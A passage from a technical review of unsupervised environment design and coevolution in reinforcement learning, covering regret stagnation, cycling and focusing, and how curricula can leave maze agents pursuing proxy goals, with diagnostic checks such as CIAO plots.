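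Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the agents failed mainly because they trained on levels where they never earned any reward. These would include impossible mazes and solvable ones that were too hard for a beginner. But the agents started untrained. A mouse already skilled at running to the corner would earn no reward in walled-off mazes or in many mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so the adversary would gain nothing by choosing one kind over the other. Some of the mazes it chose might then still provide useful training, though the experiment did not test this.

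*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* reports an experiment in which an agent controlled a simulated hopping robot while an adversary applied extra forces to the robot's joints. Over the first 300 rounds, the adversary's maximum force rose from a tenth of the robot's own strength to all of it. With a return-minimising adversary, the robot's reward fell to zero once the adversary reached full strength, and it stayed there. PAIRED's adversary had the same power but kept the task manageable, and its agent coped better with changes in mass and friction.

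The paper also compares agents in two difficult mazes. Agents trained against a return-minimising adversary succeeded in 10% of attempts at the first and none at the second. PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% and 18% respectively, and agents trained with domain randomization never succeeded in either.

### When one of PAIRED's agents stops improving

PAIRED's adversary gains nothing from impossible levels, but its score depends on a second agent, the antagonist, which may stop learning. In *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) trained agents to do tasks such as filling in forms and booking flights on artificial websites. They note that if the antagonist gets stuck, the adversary can no longer train the protagonist beyond the antagonist's level. In their experiments, the original PAIRED failed to learn. One reason they give is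 that the two agents often earned nearly the same return, especially early on, which left the adversary with little to learn from.

Their modified method, Flexible PAIRED, treats whichever agent does better as the antagonist. If the agents' returns are A and P, the adversary's score is

max(A, P) − (A + P)/2 = |A − P|/2

This worked considerably better than the original. But the right-hand side shows that the score is still zero when the agents do equally badly, so the adversary cannot detect a mistake they share.

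Gur and colleagues recognise that the score can still carry too little information. For example, on a shopping page with many elements but only one useful button, both agents mostly receive similar penalties. The researchers therefore added a term that favours simpler websites while the better agent earns little reward, and more complicated ones once it succeeds. With this term, agents exceeded an 80% success rate on some of the easiest test tasks.

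The opposite problem appears when the antagonist learns and the protagonist does not. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, found this in a car-racing simulation where the adversary draws each track by placing 12 control points. The adversary's early tracks exploited the protagonist's weaknesses, and the protagonist never recovered. The antagonist kept driving well as the tracks became much simpler, but after five million training steps the protagonist still could not drive round tracks that the antagonist handled easily. Both agents used the same learning algorithm and trained on the same tracks.

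Unlike with the disengaged strings, the adversary's score stayed above zero here, and the tracks were well within the reach of an agent trained in the same way. PAIRED chose the easiest levels that only the antagonist could solve, as intended, but the protagonist did not learn from them.

Mediratta and colleagues also found that PAIRED's adversary often settled on a narrow set of designs before training finished. In one environment, its mazes became steadily emptier. They tried two remedies: an entropy bonus, which rewards the adversary and both agents for varying their choices, and behavioural cloning, which trains the protagonist to imitate the antagonist.

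| Training method | Average solve rate on 12 test mazes |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with cloning | 18% |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 45% |
| PAIRED with both | 59% |
| Robust level replay | 64% |

These averages come from five training runs per method. In car racing, the best version combined the entropy bonus with cloning in both directions, so each agent also imitated the other. It beat robust level replay on tracks modelled on real Formula 1 circuits.

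Cloning could lead the protagonist to learn the wrong goal. If the antagonist runs to the corner, a protagonist that imitates it will learn to do the same. Cloning also reduces the difference between the agents' returns, which is the only signal PAIRED's adversary can use to find mistakes. Mediratta and colleagues measured success on test levels and did not examine which goals the agents learned.

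### Stagnation at the regret bound

Even an adversary that measures regret exactly can choose levels where the agent has nothing left to learn, such as the T-shaped mazes where the agent has to guess which arm is correct. The adversary keeps choosing these levels because their regret stays high, even though the agent could still improve on other levels with lower regret. Beukman and colleagues call this problem regret stagnation.

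Their lever game shows how little a minimax regret policy may have to learn. The agent pulls one of 64 levers, earning 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. In some levels it can see which lever is correct. In the rest the correct lever is hidden, and the rewards and penalties are ten times as large. The agent can do no better than guess in the hidden levels, which earns −9.7 on average, a regret of 19.7. In the visible levels, even always pulling a wrong lever gives a regret of only 2. An agent that guesses in every level, ignoring the answer even when it can see it, therefore still has the lowest possible worst-case regret.

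The researchers' algorithm, ReMiDi, solves a series of smaller problems:

1. *Find a minimax regret policy.* Train an agent and an adversary until neither can improve against the other.
2. *Protect what the policy does in the chosen levels.* Record every sequence of observations and actions that can occur when the policy plays the adversary's levels, and hold the policy fixed in those situations.
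3. *Move to the other levels.* Start a new adversary that can choose only from the remaining levels, and change the policy only in situations that step 2 did not protect.
4. *Repeat.* Protect the new behaviour too, and continue until some adversary has chosen every level.

Beukman and colleagues prove that each round preserves the agent's overall worst-case regret and leaves its regret in earlier levels unchanged. They also prove that its worst regret over the remaining levels never rises, because the agent can always keep its previous policy. The theorem assumes that every round reaches an equilibrium.

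The practical version of ReMiDi builds on robust level replay and switches to a new buffer after a fixed period, instead of checking for an equilibrium. Before storing a new level, the program plays the agent's actions in the levels from earlier buffers and compares the observations. If the new level looks identical to an earlier one throughout, the program rejects it. If the two look the same only at first, the program can store the new level, but it trains the agent only on the part after they diverge. The maze experiments used four buffers of 256 levels each.

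All the buffers train the same neural network, so training on later levels can still change behaviour learned on earlier ones. The program does not return to old buffers to correct this, so step 2 is only approximate in practice.

The researchers compared ReMiDi with level replay, using exact regret wherever they could calculate it and running each method ten times in the larger environments. In the lever game, neither method did better than guessing when the answer was hidden. When it was visible, ReMiDi's agents always chose correctly, while level replay's agents failed.

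In a mixture of T-shaped and ordinary mazes, level replay trained its agents almost entirely on the T-shaped ones. They did poorly on unfamiliar ordinary mazes, and ReMiDi's agents did better. In another experiment, the adversary could blank out everything the agent saw. Level replay trained its agents almost entirely on these blanked-out levels, yet they still solved many test mazes in which they could see. ReMiDi's agents again did better.

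The last experiment used simulated walking robots. In some levels, the robot had to walk despite disturbances to its movements. In others, it had to guess an unseen action for a very large reward or penalty. The researchers then tested the robots' walking without disturbances.

| Robot | Level replay | Return-minimising adversary | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
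| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

These are large differences, but Beukman and colleagues designed every environment to include irreducible regret. They acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual regret estimates are inaccurate. Better estimates might therefore make stagnation more common. Exact regret worked well in Keys and Chests, but a designer who replaces a poor estimate with it may run into stagnation if the agent cannot see everything it needs.

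Learnability does not reliably avoid the problem. An agent that chooses an arm of a T-shaped maze at random succeeds half the time, so its learnability score is 0.25, the maximum. The score does not distinguish an agent that is still learning from one that cannot do better than guess. Monette and colleagues extend learnability to tasks with more than two outcomes by using the variance of the agent's returns, but guessing produces high variance too.

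### A proxy goal that training no longer corrects

Stagnation raises more concern about wrong goals than the return-minimising experiments do, because the agent may already be capable when useful training stops. Suppose a mouse has learned to navigate mazes and run to the corner. Its highest regret in mazes with the cheese elsewhere is 0.9, while its regret in the T-shaped mazes is 1. A regret-maximising adversary will fill the curriculum with T-shaped mazes. The distinguishing share then falls to zero, and training no longer penalises running to the corner, even though the mouse still has the wrong goal.

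Long training on T-shaped mazes might also make the mouse forget how to navigate, which would leave it incompetent instead. The blindfold experiment suggests this isn't inevitable, since its agents could solve many ordinary mazes after training on almost none. But those agents did not first learn a proxy goal, so the experiment shows only that a stagnant curriculum can produce a fairly capable agent.

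No one appears to have measured whether stagnation preserves a proxy goal. Beukman and colleagues recorded success rates, returns and the levels their adversaries chose, but not which goals the agents pursued. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did measure goals, but in worlds where the agent could see the whole level, so irreducible regret could not arise.

To test this directly, researchers could add T-shaped or blindfolded levels to Cheese in the Corner and start with mice that already run to the corner. They could train some with level replay and others with ReMiDi, using exact regret, and compare how often each group goes to the cheese or the corner. ReMiDi should do better, because its later adversaries have to stop choosing the T-shaped mazes and could choose mazes with the cheese outside the corner.

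### Signs to log during training

Designers can detect much of this by recording the agent's success rate on each training level, the adversary's average score, and the share of unsolvable levels.

| Pattern in the records | Possible cause | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Success near 0 on almost every level | Impossible levels, or levels far beyond the agent's ability | Compare the unsolvable share with the generator's natural rate |
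| Success near 1 and a score near 0 | Mastery, or an adversary that misses distinguishing levels | Test on held-out distinguishing levels |
| A high score that stays flat, with some successes | Irreducible regret | Look for levels that appear identical to the agent but require different actions |
| One PAIRED agent far ahead while levels become simpler | The other agent has fallen behind | Test both agents on a fixed set of easy levels |

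Success rates need to be measured separately for each level, because an average can hide disengagement. If the agent always solves half its levels and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 50%, but every level has zero learnability. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge measure disengagement as the difference between two populations' average scores, which would also be zero in this case.

Variety among the levels does not rule out disengagement either. Cartlidge and Bullock point out that two diverse populations can still be disengaged if every member of one beats every member of the other. Similarly, a buffer may hold thousands of different wall layouts, all with the cheese out of reach. In simple mazes, a shortest-path program can identify these levels. Where no such program exists, a designer can give the agent extra attempts at the highest-scoring levels, or train a separate copy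 on them for a while. If the copy improves, the levels are solvable and the agent can still learn from them. If it does not, they may be impossible, too hard for now, or dependent on information the agent cannot see.

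## Cycling: when the agent returns to goals it had dropped

An agent in a cycling curriculum keeps learning, unlike one in a disengaged curriculum, but it forgets old lessons as it learns new ones and later has to relearn them. This can look healthy during training because the agent keeps improving at the levels it currently faces.

### Rock-paper-scissors and the matching game

Cycling is easiest to see in games that are intransitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C. In rock-paper-scissors, if one population mostly plays paper, its opponents learn to play scissors. The first population then switches to rock, the opponents switch to paper, and so on. Each switch improves results against the current opponents, but both populations eventually return to the strategies they started with.

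Cartlidge and Bullock simulated this in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (2004) with two populations of 20 players, each defined by its chances of choosing rock, paper and scissors. At generation 120 of a representative run, the best player in one population always played paper. Within five generations, scissors dominated the other population. The first population then moved to rock, the second to paper, the first to scissors and the second to rock. By about generation 165, the first population's best player was playing paper again.

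A player that chooses each of three moves equally often cannot be exploited, and mutation could easily produce such players. But every strategy earns the same average score against an opponent who mixes evenly. Selection therefore doesn't keep a population at the even mixture, and once the population favours one move, its opponents can exploit that.

Besides their game of counting ones, Cartlidge and Bullock studied a matching game between 50 hosts and 50 parasites, again strings of 100 bits. A host tries to match a parasite's bits, and the parasite tries to avoid a match. Each contest compares them only at the positions where the parasite has ones or only at those where it has zeros, and the host wins if it matches at least 30 of those bits. A parasite with 50 ones is equally likely to be tested on its ones or its zeros. With 57 ones, it is tested on its ones about 88% of the time.

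A host made entirely of ones does very well in contests over ones and loses every contest over zeros. In a typical run, the hosts accumulated ones, so the parasites accumulated zeros, which moved the contests to zeros. The hosts then switched to zeros, the parasites went back to ones, and the cycle repeated. Cartlidge and Bullock say the best overall strategy is a generalist that can match some parasites in either kind of contest, but the hosts did not settle on it.

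One remedy, resource sharing, splits the point for beating an opponent among everyone who beats it, which rewards players for winning where others lose. It stopped the cycling, but the hosts divided into two groups of specialists, each very weak in half the contests. The other remedy, reduced virulence with λ = 0.5, led the hosts to become generalists, because the parasites put less pressure on them to concentrate on one kind of contest.

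### Why the regret game does not force cycles

In rock-paper-scissors, every move loses to another move. But when the agent can see the level, one policy can have zero regret on every level, which is the basis of Theorem 2. If training finds such a policy and keeps it, the adversary can no longer find a level where the agent has regret.

Hidden information can make cycling return, as in the T-shaped mazes. If the mouse tends to turn left, a regret-maximising adversary puts the cheese on the right. The mouse then learns to turn right, and the adversary moves the cheese to the left. The only policy the adversary cannot exploit is to pick each option with equal probability, as in rock-paper-scissors.

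Even with full information, the agent may fail to keep the best policy. A small network may be unable to represent the right behaviour in all levels at once, so learning some levels means getting worse at others. A larger network may have the capacity but still overwrite old behaviour when training stops including the old levels.

Gradient learning can also circle without any forgetting. Suppose the agent controls a number x and wants the product xy to be small, while the adversary controls y and wants it to be large. Neither can gain by moving alone when both numbers are zero. If both sides take gradient steps at the same time with step size η, the new values are

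x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx

so x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²). With η = 0.1, the pair spirals outwards and is about 65% further from the balance point after 100 steps. Each side is moving in the direction that helps it at that moment.

### Two proxy goals and an adversary without memory

This invented example shows how a curriculum could make an agent alternate between wrong goals. The true goal is for a mouse to reach the cheese, and the proxy goals are to reach the corner and to reach the dish. In "dish mazes", the cheese is on the dish, away from the corner. In "corner mazes", the cheese is in the corner and the dish is somewhere else. The mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, with no penalty for delay, and it stays at its preferred place once it gets there.

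| Policy | Regret in dish mazes | Regret in corner mazes | Average over an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Go to the dish | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Go to the cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary without memory trains the mouse only on the kind of maze where the mouse's regret is currently highest. If the mouse runs to the corner, the adversary gives it only dish mazes. Going to the cheese and going to the dish both work perfectly there, and the mouse learns to go to the dish if that is easier to learn. The adversary then switches to corner mazes, where running to the corner works again.

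Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, describe the same four-step loop for evolving populations. Each side has two strategies, and whenever one side switches, the strategy the other side abandoned becomes advantageous again.

The loop can end, because at each switch the mouse might learn to go to the cheese. If the chance of this is 10% per switch, there is a 35% chance that the mouse is still alternating after ten switches. The chance per switch could be much lower if both proxies are far easier to learn than the true goal. A mouse that has learned to go to the cheese could also relapse. It has zero regret in both kinds of maze, so the adversary's objective favours neither, and a long run of dish mazes would not penalise a drift back to the dish.

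If training mixes both kinds of maze equally, an agent that follows either proxy loses 0.5 reward on average, while one that goes to the cheese loses none, so training constantly pushes the agent towards the true goal. But if 95% of the mazes are dish mazes, an agent that goes to the dish loses only 0.05 on average, and imperfect training might not correct it.

The mixture also does not correct a third wrong policy, which is to go to the corner if the cheese is there and otherwise go to the dish. Only a maze with the cheese away from both places would expose this policy. Such a maze also exposes the other two proxies, so an adversary that could find enough of these mazes would not need to alternate. Most distinguishing levels in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' dish world were of this kind. Cycling between proxies is therefore more likely when each available level exposes only one of them.

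### The hall of fame

Coevolution researchers have mainly tried to prevent cycling by making the current population face old opponents. Rosin and Belew (1997), in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution*, introduced the "hall of fame", which saves good individuals from earlier generations as opponents. A player can then no longer succeed by exploiting the latest opponents if that makes it lose to older ones. They tested the hall of fame, along with two other techniques, on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe.

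*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of progress. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is against opponents of earlier generations, and global progress is against all possible opponents. A cycling population makes local progress indefinitely.

Simione and Nolfi ran plain coevolution of simulated predator and prey robots five times, for 150,000 generations each. They found no evidence of historical or global progress, although the robots kept improving against their current opponents. Their own method, Generalist, did much better. It trains 10 robots against 10 opponents, then tests them against all 80 opponents and discards those that improved only against the 10 they trained with. Predators from generation 150,000 scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation and about 0.6 against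 prey from generation 10,000.

A hall of fame does not guarantee the same result. In an experiment Nolfi and Floreano reported in 1998, robots evolved against an archive of old opponents got better at beating those opponents. But according to Simione and Nolfi, the robots ended up less effective than ones evolved without an archive. Casas reports that Nolfi and Floreano attributed this to the archive gradually shifting selection from current opponents towards past ones. If the archive gains one opponent per generation and the program draws from it uniformly, the newest opponent accounts for only 0.1% of the draws after 1,000 generations.

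The later results are more favourable. Nolfi and Pagliuca compared a hall of fame with three other methods, using ten runs of 75 billion simulated steps for each. All four eventually produced global progress, but with the hall of fame the robots sometimes got worse along the way. Only the Generalist method produced steady improvement.

When the researchers tested the best predators from each method against the best prey from all four, the hall-of-fame predators averaged 0.28 and the Generalist predators 0.57. None of the four methods was plain coevolution, so the comparison does not show how much the archive contributed. They also used a newer evolutionary algorithm that carries momentum from earlier updates, which they suggest helps preserve solutions that worked against earlier opponents.

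An archive also helps little if everything in it is alike. In *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution*, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014) gave predators and prey a hall of fame, but 23 of 30 runs still converged on the same kind of predator, which drives forward at full speed and chases any prey it sees.

A more recent alternative keeps a single past individual as a reference point and replaces it only under strict conditions. Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, tested this on rock-paper-scissors. A plain evolutionary method finished further from the even mixture than it started, while the version with a reference individual removed over 99% of its initial distance from that mixture. In a version of the game with 1,000 moves, the method with a reference individual removed only about 4%.

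### How a level buffer differs

A level buffer also stores old challenges, but it doesn't protect against cycling in the same way as the hall of fame, because a level tends to be dropped from the buffer once the agent masters it. An opponent enters the hall of fame because it was good in its own time, and it stays there even after later players learn to beat it.

In the two-proxy example, suppose the buffer is full of dish mazes when the mouse learns to go to the dish. The regret of those mazes drops to zero, so any new corner maze, with a regret of 1, can replace one of them. With 4,096 slots and batches of 256 new levels, corner mazes could fill the whole buffer in 32 batches if they made up half of the new mazes. No dish mazes would then be left to stop the mouse from returning to the corner. If only 1% of new mazes were corner mazes, replacing the buffer would take about 1,600 batches,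 and it would hold both kinds for much longer. ACCEL could shorten that time by making many edited copies of the corner mazes already in the buffer.

Sharing the buffer does not guarantee equal training either. While the mouse was going to the dish, level replay would mostly draw corner mazes when sampling by score. The staleness term, which favours levels not replayed recently, partly counteracts this. If staleness decides 30% of the draws, dish mazes still in the buffer could get a substantial part of that 30%.

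Another problem is that level replay updates a level's score only when the agent plays that level, so each score describes an earlier version of the agent. The program soon replays a level whose score is too high and corrects it, but it rarely replays one whose score is too low and may discard it first. When the mouse forgets a maze it had mastered, that maze's score is too low.

Monette and colleagues avoid stale scores by testing the agent on every level in the buffer at each round of training, which requires extra simulation. In the version of their method that they analyse mathematically, the set of levels never changes and every level keeps a small minimum probability of being chosen, much like a hall of fame. In practice, they usually add new levels and discard the lowest-scoring ones, so mastered levels can still disappear. They found that a fixed set worked better in Craftax, a survival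 game where the training and test levels came from the same distribution.

Their bonus for spreading probability across levels also works against an adversary that concentrates on a single weakness, but the size of the bonus matters. Suppose the buffer holds equal numbers of dish and corner mazes and the mouse goes to the dish. Ignoring the minimum probability, the adversary's best choice gives dish mazes a share of

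1 / (1 + e^(1/α))

where α is the weight on the bonus. The share is about 12% for α = 0.5 and practically zero for α = 0.01. A small bonus therefore does little to keep both kinds of maze in training.

### What is known about cycling in environment design

The convergence proof by Monette and colleagues guarantees only that the agent reaches a locally good policy at some point during training. It does not guarantee that the agent will still have that policy when training ends, a stronger property that the researchers leave to future work. The agent could therefore cycle, reaching a good policy, leaving it and coming back, without contradicting the theorem. A designer who saves only the final agent might discard the good policy.

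The proof applies to exact regret and to other scores that rise exactly as the agent's return falls, so it does not cover learnability. Guaranteeing a precise result also takes a lot of training. Once the tolerance is small, halving it multiplies the bound on training rounds by 16.

The closest experimental evidence concerns skills rather than goals. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, trained agents with level replay in Kinetix, a simulator with a wide range of physics tasks. In one experiment, they switched training from small tasks to medium ones and back, and tested the agents throughout on hand-designed medium tasks. When training returned to small tasks, the standard agents lost much of what they had gained on medium ones, even though the researchers kept the level buffer through both switches.

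A modified agent kept more of its improvement than the standard agent did. Its training limited the size of the network's parameters, and its critic predicted a distribution over possible returns instead of a single number. Both agents used the same replay rule, so some of the standard agent's decline must have come from how it learned. Changing the learner may therefore reduce relapses even if the adversary stays the same.

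The researchers chose when to switch tasks, so the experiment does not show that an adversary would produce such a sequence on its own. They also say that testing only on medium tasks cannot distinguish forgetting from interference between tasks or from a declining ability to learn.

Another of their findings suggests how adaptive curricula could make relapses harder to notice. In the most complex tasks, the critic became much worse at ranking situations by the return the agent went on to earn. Level replay, which used the critic's errors to score levels, kept prioritizing levels that the agent rarely solved and was learning little from. With such an inaccurate critic, level replay might also fail to give an old level a high score when the agent starts failing it again, though the researchers did not test this.

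Cycling between goals in environment design remains a hypothesis. Obando-Ceron and colleagues measured performance over time but not which goals their agents pursued. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured goals, but they mainly compared finished agents and did not report whether an agent had dropped a proxy goal and later returned to it. The two-proxy example shows that this can happen if the learner favours the proxies and the adversary does not keep both kinds of level. We don't know how often real curricula meet those conditions.

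### Testing every checkpoint on earlier levels

To look for cycling, designers can save checkpoints (copies of the agent) during training, along with the levels it was training on at the time, and test each checkpoint on all the earlier sets of levels. Cliff and Miller introduced this kind of test in 1995 for evolving pursuers and evaders, and called the result a "current individual versus ancestral opponent" (CIAO) plot. Each cell shows how one generation's best individual does against the best opponent from the same or an earlier generation.

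For the mouse that alternates between the corner and the dish, the regrets would form this pattern:

| Checkpoint and its goal | Set 1: corner mazes | Set 2: dish mazes | Set 3: corner mazes | Set 4: dish mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: corner | 0 | | | |
| 2: dish | 1 | 0 | | |
| 3: corner | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| 4: dish | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each checkpoint has zero regret on its own levels, so the training curve would look excellent. The cycle is visible in the diagonal bands of ones and zeros. A mouse that had learned to go to the cheese would have zero regret on every level.

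Cartlidge and Bullock examined 22 published CIAO plots and found none with regular bands. Eight showed progress, four showed little change, and ten had an irregular patchwork that they call "tartan". When they gave their rock-paper-scissors players a more complicated genetic code, both irregular cycling and purely random drift produced tartan plots, which some researchers had taken as evidence of cycling. They could tell the two apart only by recording which moves the players favoured over time. Under cycling, changes in one population usually followed changes in the other in a predictable order, but under drift they did not.

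For a curriculum, the equivalent is to record which goal each checkpoint follows and which levels the adversary chooses. If regret on old dish mazes rises again, the mouse may have gone back to running to the corner, or it may have become worse at finding its way. Where it ends up in those mazes will usually show which. Checkpoints can miss a cycle if they are too far apart. If a full cycle takes ten million training steps and the designers save a checkpoint every ten million, every checkpoint could follow the same proxy.

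A CIAO plot measures only historical progress. Nolfi and Pagliuca also test individuals against future opponents and opponents from separate runs, which gives a better indication of global progress. Designers could similarly test each checkpoint on levels from another run's adversary. This would help if one adversary never found a certain kind of level, though two adversaries with the same generator and score may well miss the same kinds of level.

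These tests are practical in small worlds. A full CIAO plot with 20 checkpoints, 256 levels per set and at most 128 steps per level needs about 7 million steps, while one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' training runs in the cheese worlds takes 200 million. With 100 checkpoints, the plot needs about 165 million steps.

For cases where simulation takes a lot of compute, *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) describes a less demanding test called a dominance tournament. A new strategy counts as progress, and joins a list, only if it beats every strategy already on the list, and testing stops at the first defeat. A designer could keep a similar list of checkpoints, adding a new one only if it has lower average regret than the last and does no worse on any earlier set of levels. If the list stops growing while the agent's return on current levels keeps recovering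 after each switch, the agent may be cycling.

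## Focusing: when training concentrates on narrow weaknesses

A curriculum that avoids disengagement and cycling can still spend nearly all its time on a few of the agent's weaknesses. The agent then improves in those areas while the rest of its behaviour goes untested or gets worse. Coevolution researchers call this problem focusing and study it in a game where players have several abilities but each contest depends on only one.

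### The numbers game

In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Watson and Pollack (2001) designed several "numbers games" simple enough for an observer to measure real progress. In the simplest one, each player is a whole number from 0 to 100, and the higher number wins. Noble's *Co-evolutionary Design II* describes the set-up, in which two populations of 25 players evolve against each other and each player faces 15 opponents. Both populations reach the maximum.

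In the version that produces focusing, each player has ten numbers. The program finds the position where the two players differ most, and the player with the higher number there wins. A player with the maximum in all ten positions would never lose, but the populations specialise in a few numbers at a time and no such generalists evolve.

For example, suppose a specialist with the numbers (9, 2, 2) meets an all-rounder with (5, 5, 5). The specialist is 4 ahead on the first number and 3 behind on each of the others. The largest gap decides the contest, so the specialist wins even though its total is 13 and the all-rounder's is 15.

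Selection then does little to preserve the other numbers. Suppose opponents usually differ by 20 or more on the first number but by at most 5 on the second and third. A mutation that raises the first number can win contests, while one that lowers the second by 4 doesn't change who wins. The first number rises and the others drift. High values usually drift down, because there is more room below them than above. Once both populations have a first number near 100, opponents barely differ on it. Another number starts to decide the contests, and the first can then decay.

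### Focusing and circular contests

The most-different rule can also make the results of contests circular. Suppose a newcomer with the numbers (6, 6, 1) joins the specialist and the all-rounder.

| Contest | Differences | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist (9, 2, 2) against all-rounder (5, 5, 5) | +4, −3, −3 | Specialist |
| All-rounder (5, 5, 5) against newcomer (6, 6, 1) | −1, −1, +4 | All-rounder |
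| Newcomer (6, 6, 1) against specialist (9, 2, 2) | −3, +4, −1 | Newcomer |

A higher number is always better for each of the three abilities, but the results form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, because each contest reduces the three abilities to one result.

Bucci and Pollack (2003), in *Focusing versus Intransitivity*, prove that in a large class of coevolution problems, each player has a position on several dimensions, and higher is better on every one. So when results seem intransitive, the players may just have different strengths that a single win or loss cannot show. In their experiments, focusing in games without cycles could unexpectedly cause coevolutionary algorithms more trouble than intransitivity did.

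Their result is relevant to environment design, where each level can be treated as a dimension and lower regret is better on every dimension. This game has no built-in circle when the agent can see the level, but it may have millions of dimensions, and the adversary trains the agent on only a few at a time.

Watson and Pollack's games also include a more perverse case, in which players are compared only on the number where they are *closest*, and the higher value wins. Under this rule, (4, 5) loses to (1, 6), which loses to (2, 4), so the winners' totals fall from 9 to 7 to 6. Noble notes that selection here can push real ability down, unlike random drift.

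### Pareto selection and fitness sharing

One remedy is to stop adding up a player's results. A player Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Pareto coevolution selects the players that nobody dominates. Noble gives a small table of scores, to which the totals here are an addition:

| Player | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Total |
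|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| B | −2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| C | −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A dominates B, and D dominates C. Neither A nor D dominates the other, so Pareto selection keeps both. If the program kept only the player with the highest total, it would discard D, the only player that beats A.

A program cannot test every player against every possible opponent, so it finds the undominated players within each generation. Noble reports that this method produced better Texas Hold'em poker strategies than standard coevolution. In *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, Bader-Natal and Pollack also show steady progress with a Pareto-based algorithm in a numbers game. Their examples of failure come from an ordinary algorithm in a different numbers game, so the comparison does not isolate the effect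 of Pareto selection.

Pareto selection becomes less useful as the number of tests grows. If two players' scores on ten tests are unrelated, the chance that one dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. Nearly every player is then undominated, so selection eliminates few of them.

Like resource sharing in the matching game, competitive fitness sharing splits the point for each opponent among the players that beat it. Suppose nine of ten players beat opponents 1, 2 and 3, while the tenth beats only opponent 4. Counting wins gives the nine players 3 points each and the tenth player 1. With sharing, each of the nine gets 3 × 1/9 = 1/3 of a point and the tenth still gets 1, so its unusual ability survives. But as in the matching game, preserving specialists doesn't necessarily combine their skills.

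Noble also passes on a suggestion from biology that engineers may get sturdier solutions by using many different adversaries rather than one. A parasite and its host often adapt to each other in a single trait, such as the appearance of an egg, whereas crustaceans evolved hard shells in response to many predators with different ways of breaking them. For a curriculum, this would mean using several adversaries that search in different ways.

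Most of these remedies assume a population of learners. With a single agent, a designer can apply the Pareto rule to saved checkpoints. Alternatively, the designer can apply sharing to the levels by dividing a level's score by the number of similar levels already in the buffer.

### How neglect can leave a proxy goal in place

Concentrating training on narrow weaknesses could affect an agent's goal in two ways. The curriculum may never test some proxy goal, so the agent keeps it. Or it may change how often some hidden fact is true in training, so the agent acts on a wrong estimate of how likely that fact is.

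Training can correct one proxy goal while neglecting another. Suppose the mouse runs to the corner, and the cheese nearly always lies on a dish. The adversary finds high regret wherever the cheese is outside the corner, so it fills the buffer with such mazes, still with the dish under the cheese. The mouse stops running to the corner and learns to go to the dish. The cheese is now outside the corner in every training level, but it is also always on the dish. A designer who tracks only the share of levels that distinguish the cheese from the corner would think the curriculum had worked.

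An adversary that measures regret exactly should then switch to mazes with the cheese and dish apart, where regret is now highest. But training can still neglect these mazes if the generator almost never separates the two objects, if the regret estimate misses levels the mouse has never solved, or if other mazes always have higher regret. For example, if the mouse's regret is 0.5 in long, winding mazes that it cannot master and 0.3 in mazes where it visits the dish first, the adversary will keep choosing the winding ones.

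The blind spots in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' heatmaps might be a milder form of neglect, in which training covered the right kind of level but missed some cheese positions.

### Diversity in the level buffer

A buffer that ranks levels only by score can fill up with near-copies. If one maze has high regret, so will a version with a single wall moved, and training on both may teach the agent little more than training on one. *Generalization through Diversity* (Li, Varakantham and Li, 2023) therefore adds a measure of how much levels differ from each other.

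They compare what the agent does in two levels, not the levels themselves. In each level they record which situations the agent visits and which actions it takes there. The distance between the levels is the Wasserstein distance between these records, which is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. A new level's diversity score is its distance from the most similar level in the buffer. The chance of replaying a level is then

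ρ × (priority from diversity) + (1 − ρ) × (priority from estimated regret)

where ρ sets the balance between the two.

In ten runs on mazes, this method beat robust level replay by more than 20% on an overall score across eight test mazes. It also did better in simulated walking and car racing. A version that used only diversity did at least as well as level replay in mazes and beat it in five of six walking tests, so the researchers conclude that diversity helps more than estimated regret. But they estimated regret using positive value loss, which tracks true regret poorly, so the result may reflect the weakness of that estimate.

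*Marginal Benefit and Diversity Induced Unsupervised Environment Design* (Li, Li and Varakantham, 2023) selects levels for the buffer by diversity alone, which it measures by comparing representative observations from each level. Its generator estimates regret as the current agent's return minus an earlier copy's. Like PAIRED's estimate, this one misses mistakes that both agents make. Over five runs, the method beat the other methods in most walking tests but only about matched domain randomization in mazes.

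These methods could also miss variety that matters for goals. Suppose two mazes have identical walls, but the cheese is in the corner in one and in the middle in the other. A mouse that ignores the cheese takes the same path through both. If the records contain only the mouse's positions and moves, the distance between the mazes is zero, and the program may discard the maze that would reveal the mouse's goal as a duplicate. Records that include the whole maze would differ, but only by the location of one object. Thousands of different wall layouts would count as very diverse even if the cheese were always on the dish. Neither study measured which goals its agents learned.

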